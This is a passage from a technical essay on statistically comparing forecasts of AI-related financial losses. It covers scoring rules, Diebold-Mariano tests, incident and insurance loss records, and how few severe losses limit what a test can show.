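where γ(k) is the covariance between differences k quarters apart and the weights w shrink to zero for distant quarters. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring quarters, 0.25 at two quarters' distance, and so on, the true variance of the mean triples. Twenty quarters are then worth about seven independent ones.

### What the test assumes

Diebold makes one assumption, that the score differences have a constant mean, a finite variance, and covariances that depend only on how far apart two periods are. Diebold assumes nothing about how the forecasts were made, and stresses that they can come from surveys, expert judgment or a proprietary model that the tester never sees. This suits AI losses because an insurer could submit to the test without disclosing its model, and a panel of experts could compete against the insurer.

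Trends in the losses do not necessarily violate the assumption, because they may cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If a doubling of AI use doubles all losses, and both forecasters double their VaR and ES, then the log-score differences keep the same distribution. Differences in the square-root score grow by 41%, which is another reason to prefer the log score.

The finite-variance condition is harder to meet. In a quarter with a very large loss of x, in $ millions, the difference between A's and B's log scores is roughly x/30 − x/60, or x/60. This difference has infinite variance whenever the loss does, as in the running example, where the tail index is 1.5. The calculation above shows how the test works, but the normal distribution it uses isn't justified in that example, even for a long record.

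Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, change the comparison by allowing for forecasting models that are wrong and by keeping the effect of estimation error even as the record grows. In the earlier working paper, Giacomini and White (2003) explain that they are judging the whole forecasting method, including the choice of data and how the forecaster estimates the model. A correct model with many badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a crude one. An insurer that fits an elaborate model of AI accidents to a handful of claims could well forecast worse than one that uses a rule of thumb.

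Their approach also allows the data's distribution to change over time, as long as the influence of past events fades quickly enough. The working paper lists reasons to expect such changes in economic data, including new definitions, new laws and advances in software, all of which also apply to AI losses.

The data may change over time, but Nolde and Ziegel require the average expected score difference to approach a limit as the number of periods grows. Kratz (2017), replying to them in *Discussion of "Elicitability and backtesting"*, called the stationarity of the difference an important issue in practice. If A is better in early years and B later, the verdict on average accuracy depends on when the record starts and stops. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that a changing mean also inflates the usual standard error, because the formula treats the change as noise, and this can weaken the test.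 The tester should also fix the length of the record beforehand, since checking every quarter and stopping at the first significant result requires a sequential test with different thresholds.

Giacomini and White also offer a test of whether anything known in advance predicts which forecaster will do better. For AI losses, one such predictor could be a major model release in the previous quarter. Nolde and Ziegel decided against this test for choosing between a bank's model and a standard one, because the bank's model might forecast better in some circumstances and worse in others, leaving the supervisor without a decision.

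### The burden of proof and the three zones

A regulator can start from the hypothesis that a firm's forecast is at least as good as the benchmark, and pass the firm unless the record contradicts this. It can also start from the hypothesis that the forecast is at most as good, and pass the firm only if the record shows that the forecast is better. Both tests use the same statistic. If we subtract the benchmark's score from the firm's, the outcomes at the 5% level are as follows.

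| DM | Zone | If the regulator must prove the firm worse | If the firm must prove itself better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.645 | Red | Fail | Fail |
| From −1.645 to 1.645 | Yellow | Pass | Fail |
| Below −1.645 | Green | Pass | Pass |

Fissler and colleagues borrowed the colours from the Basel Committee's count of exceedances, where a bank moves from green to red as the evidence against its model gets stronger. But in their comparison, yellow means that the record doesn't show which of the two forecasts is better. Two equally good forecasters get a yellow result 90% of the time if the normal approximation holds.

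If A's forecast belongs to an insurer and B's is the benchmark, the DM of 0.31 puts the insurer in the yellow zone. The insurer passes if the regulator has the burden of proof and fails if the insurer has it. When the record is short, who has the burden of proof may affect the result more than the quality of the forecasts does.

Fissler and colleagues compare this with drug trials. A company can try to show that a new drug is better than the existing one, or only that it is no worse. Careless work tends to blur the difference between the two drugs, which hurts a company trying to prove superiority but can help one that only has to avoid looking worse. Badly recorded AI losses could blur the difference between two forecasts in the same way, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the firm. Doing so also limits the chance of approving an inferior forecast to a level the regulator chooses,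 as Nolde and Ziegel point out. The drawback is that a good forecaster may wait many years for approval.

### Evidence from simulations and stock returns

Fissler and colleagues show what a comparison adds by simulating an informed and an uninformed forecaster. Each period's mean return comes from a standard normal distribution, and only the informed forecaster knows that mean. Returns are normal around it with variance 1, so their long-run variance is 2. The table gives the share of 10,000 repetitions, each with 250 observations, in which the firm's forecast ended in the green or the red zone.

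| Test | Informed firm: green | Uninformed firm: green | Uninformed firm: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, VaR | 89.35% | 89.33% | 0% |
| Calibration, ES | 93.62% | 93.80% | 0.02% |
| Comparative, VaR | 88.23% | 0% | 88.23% |
| Comparative, VaR and ES | 87.22% | 0% | 87.22% |

(VaR alone is at level 0.99, and ES and the pair are at 0.975. In the comparative tests the other forecaster is the benchmark.)

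The calibration tests could not distinguish between the two forecasters. With losses counted as positive, the uninformed forecaster reports a VaR of 3.29 in every period, while the informed one reports 2.33 on average and raises or lowers it with the mean. In a period with an expected loss of 2, the chance that the loss exceeds the uninformed forecaster's VaR is about 10%, ten times what it should be. Exceedances are less likely than they should be in periods with low expected losses, so the total number is still right.

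Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, had already studied the Diebold-Mariano test when one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more. The simulation is an easy case because the tails are normal, the periods are independent, and the informed forecaster knows the mean exactly.

Nolde and Ziegel simulated returns with changing volatility and skewed, fairly heavy-tailed shocks. They scored 5,000 forecasts from each of nine methods that had to estimate their models, and from an optimal forecaster who knew the true process. Each method first fitted a volatility model to the latest 500 observations, assuming that the shocks were normal, Student's t or skewed t (the correct choice). It then took the tail from that assumed distribution, from resampled past shocks, or from a Pareto-type curve fitted to the largest shocks. These are six of the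 ten results for VaR and ES at level 0.975, with scores on the paper's enlarged scale.

| Shocks assumed, source of the tail | Average ES | Calibration p-value | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal forecaster | 1.297 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| Skewed t, assumed distribution | 1.287 | 0.695 | 0.220 |
| Normal, Pareto-type curve | 1.243 | 0.886 | 0.238 |
| Normal, resampled shocks | 1.218 | 0.653 | 0.245 |
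| Student's t, assumed distribution | 1.781 | 0.000 | 0.285 |
| Normal, assumed distribution | 0.863 | 0.000 | 0.397 |

The calibration test rejected only the two worst methods. Among the eight forecasters that passed, the optimal one had the lowest p-value, so ranking them by p-value would have put the best forecaster last. A one-sided version, which checks only for forecasts that are too low, also passed the Student's t method, whose average ES was 37% above the optimal forecaster's. Ranking by score put the optimal forecaster first and the three methods with the correct skewed shocks next, and many of the pairwise comparisons were conclusive.

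Nolde and Ziegel warn that if several methods pass the calibration tests, a bank has an incentive to pick the one that requires the least capital. They also found that rankings needed at least 1,000 observations to become reasonably stable, and that samples of 250 could badly distort both kinds of test.

Their second study used daily returns on the NASDAQ Composite index from 1971 to 2016, which left 10,920 days for testing six methods. This time, how a method estimated the tail mattered most. The two methods with Pareto-type tails had the best average scores for VaR and ES, whether they assumed normal or skewed shocks. The two that took the tail directly from the assumed distribution were in the red zone against most of the others. One of these, with skewed shocks, had almost the same average ES as the Pareto-type method with normal shocks (2.810 against 2.813), so the difference in their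 scores must have come from the timing of the forecasts or from the VaRs reported with them.

In the NASDAQ results, the Pareto-type method with normal shocks came first on the square-root score and second on the log score, but it failed the more demanding of Nolde and Ziegel's two calibration tests, with a p-value of 0.015. They think this conflict deserves further study, and suggest that the calibration test is sensitive to the shocks a method assumes when it fits the volatility model, while the scores depend more on how it then estimates the tail. The top log scores were also very close, at 0.9597 and 0.9607. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in their *Discussion of "Elicitability and backtesting"*, ran Diebold-Mariano tests on pairs of methods instead of relying on ranks, which is sensible when the gaps are this small.

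### Choosing the benchmark

Banks can build a benchmark from decades of daily returns. Nolde and Ziegel suggest a flexible method that does well in many circumstances, such as resampled shocks with a skewed volatility model. They point out that the standardised approaches in bank regulation can't be used as benchmarks because they set capital without forecasting anything. A policy limit or a fixed capital requirement for an AI insurer can't be used for the same reason. A regulator of AI losses would have to write a benchmark, perhaps a Pareto tail with a published index whose scale grows with exposure, and get firms to accept it before the record begins.

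Both forecasts must also refer to the same losses and use the same level, period and definition of loss. Two insurers with different clients can't be ranked by their average scores, because the one whose clients lost less that year would probably score better regardless of skill. Each insurer must instead be compared with a benchmark forecast of its own losses.

The forecasts must be made before the outcomes occur. Researchers often run competing models over old data as if they were forecasting. Diebold thinks this largely fails to protect them from choosing a model that merely fits the past, though many believe it does protect them. Someone who builds an AI loss model in 2026 already knows which incidents happened in 2025 and can hardly avoid using that knowledge.

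Even then, the test only compares a forecaster with the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark in the running example forecasts a VaR of $5 million and an ES of $15 million, a quarter of the true values. Forecaster A, which forecasts half the true values, beats the benchmark's expected log score by 0.138, about five times the margin by which B beats A. A could get green verdicts for years while forecasting half the ES that policyholders need the insurer to plan for. Nolde and Ziegel recommend comparing only forecasters that have first passed a calibration test. That test would eventually reject A, because losses exceed A's VaR in 14% of quarters instead of 5%, but over twenty quarters the binomial test would reject A only 31% of the time.

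## What AI loss records and loss estimates exist

A Diebold-Mariano test requires forecasts made in advance and a loss for every period afterwards. Counts of AI incidents, lawsuits and insurance claims are growing, but they don't measure the loss from one firm's AI in one quarter. Published estimates of future losses omit most of the inputs a scoring function requires.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public catalogue, assigns a number to each reported AI failure or misuse. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the database added another 148 between May and July 2026. The 2026 list gives a title and date for each incident, but no monetary amount.

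Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classify these entries in their own tracker, which also flags incidents with direct financial losses above $1 million. The insurance broker Gallagher says such incidents are rising steadily and that malicious actors are behind the great majority. A tester could use the flag to count large incidents, but it doesn't distinguish a $2 million loss from a $2 billion one, and the joint score for VaR and ES requires the actual size of any loss above VaR.

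Totals for AI incidents and losses depend heavily on who compiles them. The MIT tracker has 453 incidents for 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automated tracker that was adding about 330 incident reports a month that year, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That pace gives nearly 4,000 a year. One OECD entry is the plan by Barclays, a British bank, to cut about 5,000 jobs, which an AI-generated summary classifies as significant economic harm to employees. If those jobs paid $60,000 a year on average, one year's lost wages would be $300 million, but most insurers would put the AI loss at zero.

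Databases also add some incidents years after they happen. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database included a video from 2023 that apparently used AI to imitate the footballer Luka Modrić. Anyone who scored a forecast for 2023 in early 2024 would have used a record without that video.

### Lawsuits

The largest published count of lawsuits comes from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and the specialist AI insurer Testudo. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports more than 700 American suits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with growth of 978% from 2021 to 2025. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the same 978% to the cumulative number of suits, which differs from growth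 in new filings. Gallagher also refers to over 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning, which can be consistent with the 700 because many of the older suits may have ended.

Trends have similar problems. Some of the apparent acceleration in AI-related securities class actions could come from a change of source. The insurer Allianz Commercial counts seven in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, traces the 2023 and 2025 figures to Cornerstone Research and the 2026 figure to a blog, The D&O Diary.

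A lawsuit is also only an allegation of loss, and the Gallagher Re count includes suits that a policyholder would hardly call AI accidents, such as patent disputes between developers. Patent claims make up 11.9% of the suits and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% allege personal injury through breaches of privacy or mishandled personal data.

AI accidents may never reach a court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an incident database with American federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems account for 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance account for 15% of the incidents, while similar topics account for less than 5% of the opinions. A loss record built from court opinions would therefore contain few of the failures that a forecast for AI agents mainly covers.

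*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that deploy AI rarely appear in the study, although they would buy much of the insurance against AI losses. They may lose little, or they may settle quietly with their customers, and Expected Shortfall would be very different in the two cases.

### Insurance claims

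Insurance claims are useful records because someone has already priced the loss. On current claims data, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to the Allianz Commercial press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). Yet business leaders ranked AI second among all risks in the company's 2026 survey, up from tenth. Allianz Commercial is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros and expects cases such as vehicle accidents and shareholder suits to cost the industry around $100 million in total.

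Part of the gap comes from AI losses being filed under other labels. Hinton reports that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims. Employees also use AI tools without approval, which leaves no record for an adjuster to find. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" where AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Insurers have a commercial interest in making AI risk look larger than their claims suggest, but the labelling problem exists regardless.

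Allianz Commercial proposes four categories.

| Category | AI's part in the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | AI is the main cause | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in a truck's blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is a material factor in a wider legal or business failure | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI |
| AI-accelerated | AI helps an attacker | A deepfake video call costs the engineering firm Arup £20 million |
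| AI-dependency | AI makes another failure last longer or cost more | A retailer returns to paper when an outage stops its AI-run warehouses |

The choice of which losses to count can change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars. Hinton notes that the Federal Bureau of Investigation put the cost of AI-related cybercrime to Americans at $893 million in 2025. A forecast of AI-accelerated losses should include that full amount, but a forecast of direct losses should probably include none of it.

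Even a correctly labelled claim may record only part of the loss. In Gallagher's 2026 survey, a fifth of insurance professionals said their clients had suffered AI-related losses or made claims for them. Insurance covered just over half of those losses in full, 44% in part and 3% not at all. Claims record an even smaller share of losses in cyber insurance, although that market is older. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites estimates that insurance pays for between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses.

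### What missing and capped losses do to a score

Missing losses can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In the running example, forecaster B reports the true VaR of $20 million and ES of $60 million, and forecaster A reports half of each. Suppose the record includes only half of every loss because the rest is recorded under other labels. The recorded losses then have a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $30 million, which matches A's forecast exactly, and A's expected log score is 0.013 lower than B's. A scores better than B when the record includes less than about 69% of each loss.

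The record could also capture some severe quarters in full and miss others entirely, making them look quiet. A then overtakes B when the record misses more than 43% of the quarters with losses above $10 million. In either case, a longer record only makes the tester more confident of the wrong answer.

Policy limits distort loss records in a different way, by capping payouts. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer and OpenAI's reported total cover at about $300 million. Suppose an insurer pays the whole quarterly loss in the running example up to a limit. Any limit above $20 million leaves the VaR of the payouts at $20 million but lowers their ES.

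| Limit on the quarterly payout | ES of the payouts |
|---|---|
| $25 million | $24 million |
| $50 million | $35 million |
| $300 million | $50 million |
| None | $60 million |

A forecast of $35 million is correct for an insurer with a $50 million limit, but far too low for a regulator who wants to know how much harm the AI does. Contracts between companies also limit how much of a loss is paid. Risk & Insurance reports that AI vendors typically cap their liability at twelve months of fees, so the amount a customer recovers from a vendor may be a poor measure of the customer's loss.

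Insurers can also change what they cover partway through a loss record. CSIS cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. An insurer that adopts such an exclusion will record fewer AI losses the next quarter, even if its customers suffer more of them.

### Disputed causes, late settlements and harms without a price

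When an AI system costs someone money, its developer, the data providers, the firm that installed it and the user may all blame one another. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes the resulting losses as spread across several kinds of insurance policies. A single event can therefore appear several times in one record and be missing from another. In Hinton's example, an insurer could file a privacy violation by a facial recognition tool as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

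*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that many failures are silent. An agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results without crashing, so the loss may surface long after the quarter in which it began. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and others take months or years to resolve. Because a tester who waits for every case will never finish, any completed test will miss some of the largest losses, which probably take the longest to resolve.

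Including deaths in a loss record in dollars requires a value for each death, and the available figures differ widely. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million, according to Tufts Now. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the loss of life in the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $14 billion in today's money, or a little under $5 million for each of the nearly 3,000 victims. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent would imply $20 million per person. None of these figures is wrong for its own purpose, but in the running example an accident that kills three people stays below the VaR at $5 million per death and reaches the forecast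 ES at $20 million.

Security harms are even harder to price. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an internal AI agent at Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. If nobody misused the data, the exposure may have cost Meta nothing, though the company would surely have paid something to avoid it.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over the text it used to train its models. Tufts Now calls this the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement is about six times the Tesla verdict and larger than the FBI's figure for a year of losses from AI-related cybercrime.

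Whether the Anthropic settlement is an AI loss depends on the definition. It would fit the AI-related category in Allianz Commercial's scheme, because the loss arises from a legal dispute in which AI is a material factor. John Farley of Gallagher divides AI risks into attackers using AI as a weapon and AI not performing as intended. The settlement fits neither group, because the dispute was about how people at Anthropic obtained and used text, and it could have arisen even if the models worked perfectly. If the quantity being forecast is harm to society, the size of the settlement may not measure it, because the payment moves money from Anthropic to authors and publishers, and the harm is whatever they lost beforehand.

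Sellers reports, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that insurance didn't cover the full $1.5 billion settlement, so a record of insurance claims would contain only part of the loss. A record could also date the loss to the quarter when Anthropic copied the text, when the authors sued or when the parties settled, or to the quarters in which Anthropic pays.

Whether to count the settlement would affect the scores more than anything else. If a loss of $1.5 billion occurred in the running example, A's log score for that quarter would be 49.8 and B's 24.8. A gains about 0.035 on B in a quiet quarter, so A would need roughly 720 quiet quarters, or 180 years, to make up the difference. Excluding the settlement would mean comparing A and B only on the ordinary quarters. The tester must decide before seeing the loss, because afterwards everyone will know which forecaster each choice favours.

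My own view would be to exclude it from a forecast about AI accidents and include it in one about a developer's solvency.

### Reporting laws and shared databases

Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk uses and from providers of general-purpose models, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that much of the information will go only to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A regulator could use such reports to run a comparative test, but outsiders couldn't check it.

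CSIS proposes a federal incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on the confidential system that American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. CSIS regards this as the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers lack data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes a voluntary, anonymized database at NIST, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a pool of insurers' own claims data. Its proposed fields include the estimated loss, the type of harm, the root cause, and the start and end dates.

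These proposals would help an insurer estimate a distribution of losses, but they would help less with grading forecasts. To compare a loss with a firm's forecast, a tester has to know which firm had the loss, and anonymous records leave this out. An independent body could hold the firms' identities and release only the scores. A tester also needs to know when each loss entered the database and how its entry later changed, to reconstruct what the database contained on a given day.

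### What the published estimates contain

People estimate future AI losses for different purposes, and few of them try to make forecasts that can be scored.

| Estimate | Defined loss | Period | Probability | VaR or ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warning to investors, as Sellers summarizes it | No | No | No | Neither |
| $100 billion catastrophe scenario | Direct damage | No | No | Neither |
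| SB 53 threshold | Casualties or property damage in one incident | No | No | Neither |
| Proposed 1-in-250-year loss estimate | Set for each scenario | One year | 0.4% | VaR |
| Compound Poisson model | Chosen by the modeller | Chosen by the modeller | Yes | Both |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes a $100 billion disaster that could erase several trillion dollars of American output over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. The paper gives no probability, so the scenario can't be converted into ES. If such a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, it contributes $10 billion to annual ES at level 0.99, but at 1 in 10,000 it contributes $1 billion.

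The same work also shows that the size of a loss estimate depends heavily on which losses it includes. It puts the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion, of which deaths and property damage account for $56 billion. A forecaster who predicted one of these figures would appear badly wrong if scored against the other.

SB 53's threshold defines which risks the law covers but doesn't measure how likely they are. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, but they can do so in words rather than numbers. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, such as whether a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. These are sensible tools for deciding on safeguards, but they can't be scored against a quarter's losses.

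Insurers come closer to the required pair of VaR and Expected Shortfall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* asks modelling firms for the losses that AI catastrophes would exceed once in 100 or once in 250 years, which are annual VaRs at levels 0.99 and 0.996. A firm that had simulated the losses could also calculate the Expected Shortfall, the average loss beyond each VaR, with almost no extra work.

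There is some evidence that insurers can estimate rare events in a new technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time gave one per 20,000. Over 4,000 reactor-years, the insurers' estimate implies about ten incidents, while the government's implies about a one-in-five chance of at least one. Experience could show which estimate was closer because both gave a frequency per reactor-year. However, both covered only frequency, not the size of losses, and AI has no unit of exposure as settled as the reactor-year.

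A compound Poisson model combines frequency with size. The number of incidents in a quarter, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, each incident has a random cost y, and the quarter's loss is their sum:

x = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N.

Suppose severe incidents happen on average once in ten quarters (λ = 0.1), and each costs at least $12.6 million, with a tail index of 1.5. The chance of a quarterly loss above $20 million is then about 5%, so VaR at level 0.95 is about $20 million. ES is $61.5 million, close to the $60 million in the running example. The difference comes from quarters with more than one incident.

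Calculating VaR and ES is routine given the incident rate λ and the distribution of costs, but both are hard to estimate because twenty quarters would contain only two severe incidents on average. CSIS lists loss frequency and maximum possible loss among the insurability criteria that generative AI fails outright. Expert judgment can make up for some of the missing data. SaferAI, a French non-profit, models AI-assisted cyberattacks using estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. Such a model can produce VaR and ES if it simulates total losses over a fixed period.

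None of the estimates in the table is a published pair of VaR and ES for defined AI losses over a stated period.

### A forecast that could be graded

The following specimen uses an invented retailer whose AI agents handle refunds, with the numbers from the running example.

| Item | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | The retailer's insurer, which files the forecast with the regulator by 15 December 2026 |
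| Covered systems | Every AI agent that can issue or approve refunds for the retailer, whichever model it runs on |
| Loss | Money that the retailer, its customers or third parties lose through an agent's action or output, before insurance pays; each dollar counts once |
| Exclusions | Disputes over training data, falls in the share price, and harms without a market price, which the adjuster lists separately |
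| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027, by the date of the agent's action |
| Level (α) | 0.95 |
| VaR (v) | $20 million |
| ES (e) | $60 million, averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes |
| Cut-off for revisions | 31 March 2030; open claims enter at the adjuster's estimate on that day |
| Who decides | A loss adjuster whom the regulator appoints before the period starts, with access to the agents' logs |

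The loss here is the full amount, with no deduction for losses that human staff would have caused. This overstates the loss the AI added, but it avoids a dispute over what would have happened without the AI. A regulator who prefers Srivastava's incremental loss could set the baseline by formula, for example 0.3% of the value of all refunds, so that both forecasters know it in advance.

With the cut-off, the insurer is forecasting the loss as the adjuster knows it on 31 March 2030, including estimates for open claims. A loss that surfaces in 2031 doesn't count. Three years is a compromise. If every quarter has the same delay, a twenty-quarter record covering January 2027 to December 2031 won't be complete until the end of 2034. The regulator could publish provisional scores after one year, as long as nobody treats them as final.

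The adjuster's rules for doubtful cases need as much care as the numbers. Under the specimen's rules, a loss counts if a customer tricks an AI agent into paying a false refund, because the agent took the action, but not if a thief uses a deepfake to persuade a human employee to pay. A different rule could also be reasonable, but the benchmark forecast has to use the same one, and both forecasters have to see it before they choose their numbers.

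## What the test can show when severe losses are few

Nearly all the information about VaR and ES comes from exceedances. If a VaR forecast is right, the expected number of exceedances is the number of periods times 1−α.

| Record | Level | Expected exceedances | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 trading days | 0.975 | 6.25 | 0.2% |
| 20 quarters | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 10 years of annual forecasts | 0.995 | 0.05 | 95% |

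A bank's trading desk has about six exceedances a year at the level the Basel Committee chose for ES. An annual VaR forecast at level 0.995 should be exceeded once in 200 years on average, and ten years will probably pass without an exceedance even if the forecast is much too low. If losses have a tail index of 1.5, the chance of no exceedance in ten years is 87% when the forecast is half the true VaR, and 18% when it is one tenth.

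### Why a quiet record favours the lower forecast

If the loss in a quarter is no larger than v, the indicator in the Fissler-Ziegel formula is zero, and the score becomes

S = (1−α)[g(v) + H(e) + H′(e)(v − e)].

The score now depends only on the forecast, not on the size of the loss. Raising v changes the score at the rate (1−α)[g′(v) + H′(e)], which is positive because g never falls and H always rises. Raising e changes the score at the rate (1−α)H″(e)(v − e), where H″ is the rate at which the slope of H changes. H″ is negative because H is concave, and v − e is negative whenever ES is above VaR, so their product is positive and a higher ES also raises the score.

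Forecaster A from the earlier examples reports half the true VaR and ES, and forecaster B reports the true values. In a quarter with a loss below $10 million, raising A's ES from $30 million to B's $60 million increases the score, and then raising VaR from $10 million to $20 million increases it again. Lower scores are better, so A beats B for every choice of g and H that the class allows.

If one forecaster has the lower VaR and the other the lower ES, which of them does better in a quiet quarter depends on which score is used. A forecast with a VaR of $20 million and an ES of $40 million beats one with a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $60 million on the log score (0.159 against 0.163, where lower is better), but loses on the square-root score (0.237 against 0.226).

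A can outscore B on a quiet record, where every quarter's loss is below $10 million, even under a strictly consistent score, because strict consistency concerns the expected score, which averages over all possible losses, including severe ones. On the log score, A gains 0.035 on B in the 86% of quarters with a loss below $10 million, but B gains 0.40 on average in the other 14%, so B has the higher expected score.

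Only 5% of twenty-quarter records have every loss below $10 million, but A can still have the lower average score after a few moderate losses. In the running example, a numerical calculation gives A the lower average score in about half of all twenty-quarter records. Over five years, the average score therefore identifies the correct forecaster about as often as random guessing would.

### Twenty quarters with a few severe losses

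If the record contains no severe losses, the score difference is the same in every quarter. Its standard deviation is then zero, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which divides by it, is undefined.

A nearly constant difference is more dangerous, because software will still compute the statistic. Suppose B's forecasts vary slightly, so that A scores better by 0.034 in ten quarters and by 0.036 in the other ten. The statistic is then about −150, which looks like overwhelming evidence for A, even though nothing has happened that could test either forecast.

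Suppose that k of the twenty quarters have losses of $100 million and the others have losses below $10 million. Positive values of the test statistic favour B, and the statistic must be at least 1.645 for a significant result at the 5% level.

| Losses of $100 million | Diebold-Mariano statistic | One-sided p-value, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
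| 4 | 1.95 | 0.03 |

The test can show that B is better than A only if at least four losses of $100 million or more occur in the twenty quarters. If B's forecast is right, the chance of that is about two in a million. That many losses would therefore also be strong evidence that B's forecast is too low.

A larger loss wouldn't help much. When both forecasts are constant, a single exceedance can never push the statistic above 1, whatever its size. Let c be A's lead in a quiet quarter, and let D be the amount by which one severe loss shifts the score difference towards B. Over n quarters the mean difference is D/n − c. Subtracting the same c from every quarter doesn't affect the spread, so the standard deviation is that of one value of D and n−1 zeros, which is D/√n. Dividing by √n again gives a standard error of D/n. The statistic is therefore

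DM = (D/n − c) / (D/n) = 1 − cn/D.

As the loss grows, D grows and the statistic approaches 1 without reaching it. In the running example, one loss of $100 million gives 0.58, one of $1 billion gives 0.96, and one of $100 billion gives 0.9996. The severe loss raises the standard error almost as fast as it raises the mean. (The calculation uses the usual sample variance, which divides by n−1. Dividing by n instead raises the limit for twenty quarters to 1.03.)

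For k exceedances of A's VaR, the limit is the square root of k(n−1)/(n−k). Over twenty quarters this is 1.45 for two exceedances and 1.83 for three, so B needs at least three to win. If there are exactly three of equal size, each has to be about $136 million or more for B to win. Twenty quarters have a 45% chance of containing at most two losses above $10 million, in which case B can't win, however large those losses are.

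The limit is also highest when the losses are equal. If one of the four $100 million losses had been $1 billion, the statistic would fall from 1.95 to 1.26, and B's win would no longer be conclusive. B's average lead would more than triple, but most of it would come from a single quarter.

A regulator could set a minimum number of exceedances of the lower VaR, announce it in advance, and apply the test only to records that reach it. This would prevent the absurd wins for A in records with few severe losses. However, it would also favour the higher forecast, because the records that qualify will contain more severe losses than usual.

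### Why resampling doesn't supply the missing losses

The normal approximation is doubtful both because there are so few exceedances and because the losses have infinite variance. Statisticians often resample the data instead.

Ziegel and colleagues compare two forecasting methods across many scores with a permutation test, which randomly switches the methods' labels to see how large a lead could arise if the labels didn't matter. They report satisfactory results in simulations but leave a formal study of the test to later work.

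In the twenty-quarter example, switching the labels A and B in a quarter reverses the sign of that quarter's difference in log score. With four losses of $100 million, B's lead is as large as the one observed only if all four severe quarters keep their original labels, which happens in one case in sixteen. The p-value is therefore 0.0625, compared with 0.03 under the normal approximation. With one, two or three such losses, the p-value is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, and the test would favor B only with five or more.

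This caution is sensible. In a record with no severe losses, however, all twenty differences favour A, and only about one random relabelling in a million would favour A as strongly. Anyone relying on the permutation test would conclude with near certainty that A is better. But the test assumes that the forecasters are interchangeable, which would be false even if their expected scores were equal, because A has many small wins and B has a few large ones.

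A bootstrap builds new records by drawing quarters at random from the old one, so it can't produce a loss larger than the largest already observed. Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey proposed one for their test of exceedance residuals. If the original record has a single exceedance, 36% of the new twenty-quarter records will have none, and the others will repeat the same loss at least once. If the original record has no exceedances, the new records won't have any either. Resampling can correct a p-value when the data represent the tail reasonably well, but twenty quarters with one exceedance contain too little information about the tail for that.

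### Rankings from 250 observations

Banks have more data, and their experience suggests roughly how much is enough. In an appendix, Nolde and Ziegel repeat their simulation of ten forecasters with 250 forecasts each instead of 5,000. One of the ten is the optimal forecaster, who knows the true process. They generate 1,000 series and count how often each forecaster has a lower average score than each rival.

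For VaR and ES at level 0.975, the optimal forecaster beat each rival in roughly 70% to 95% of the samples. The median ranks were close to those from the longer simulation. But a bank has only one history, and even a forecaster who knows the truth would lose to a good rival in more than a quarter of such histories. These comparisons use only averages, so a win may not be statistically significant.

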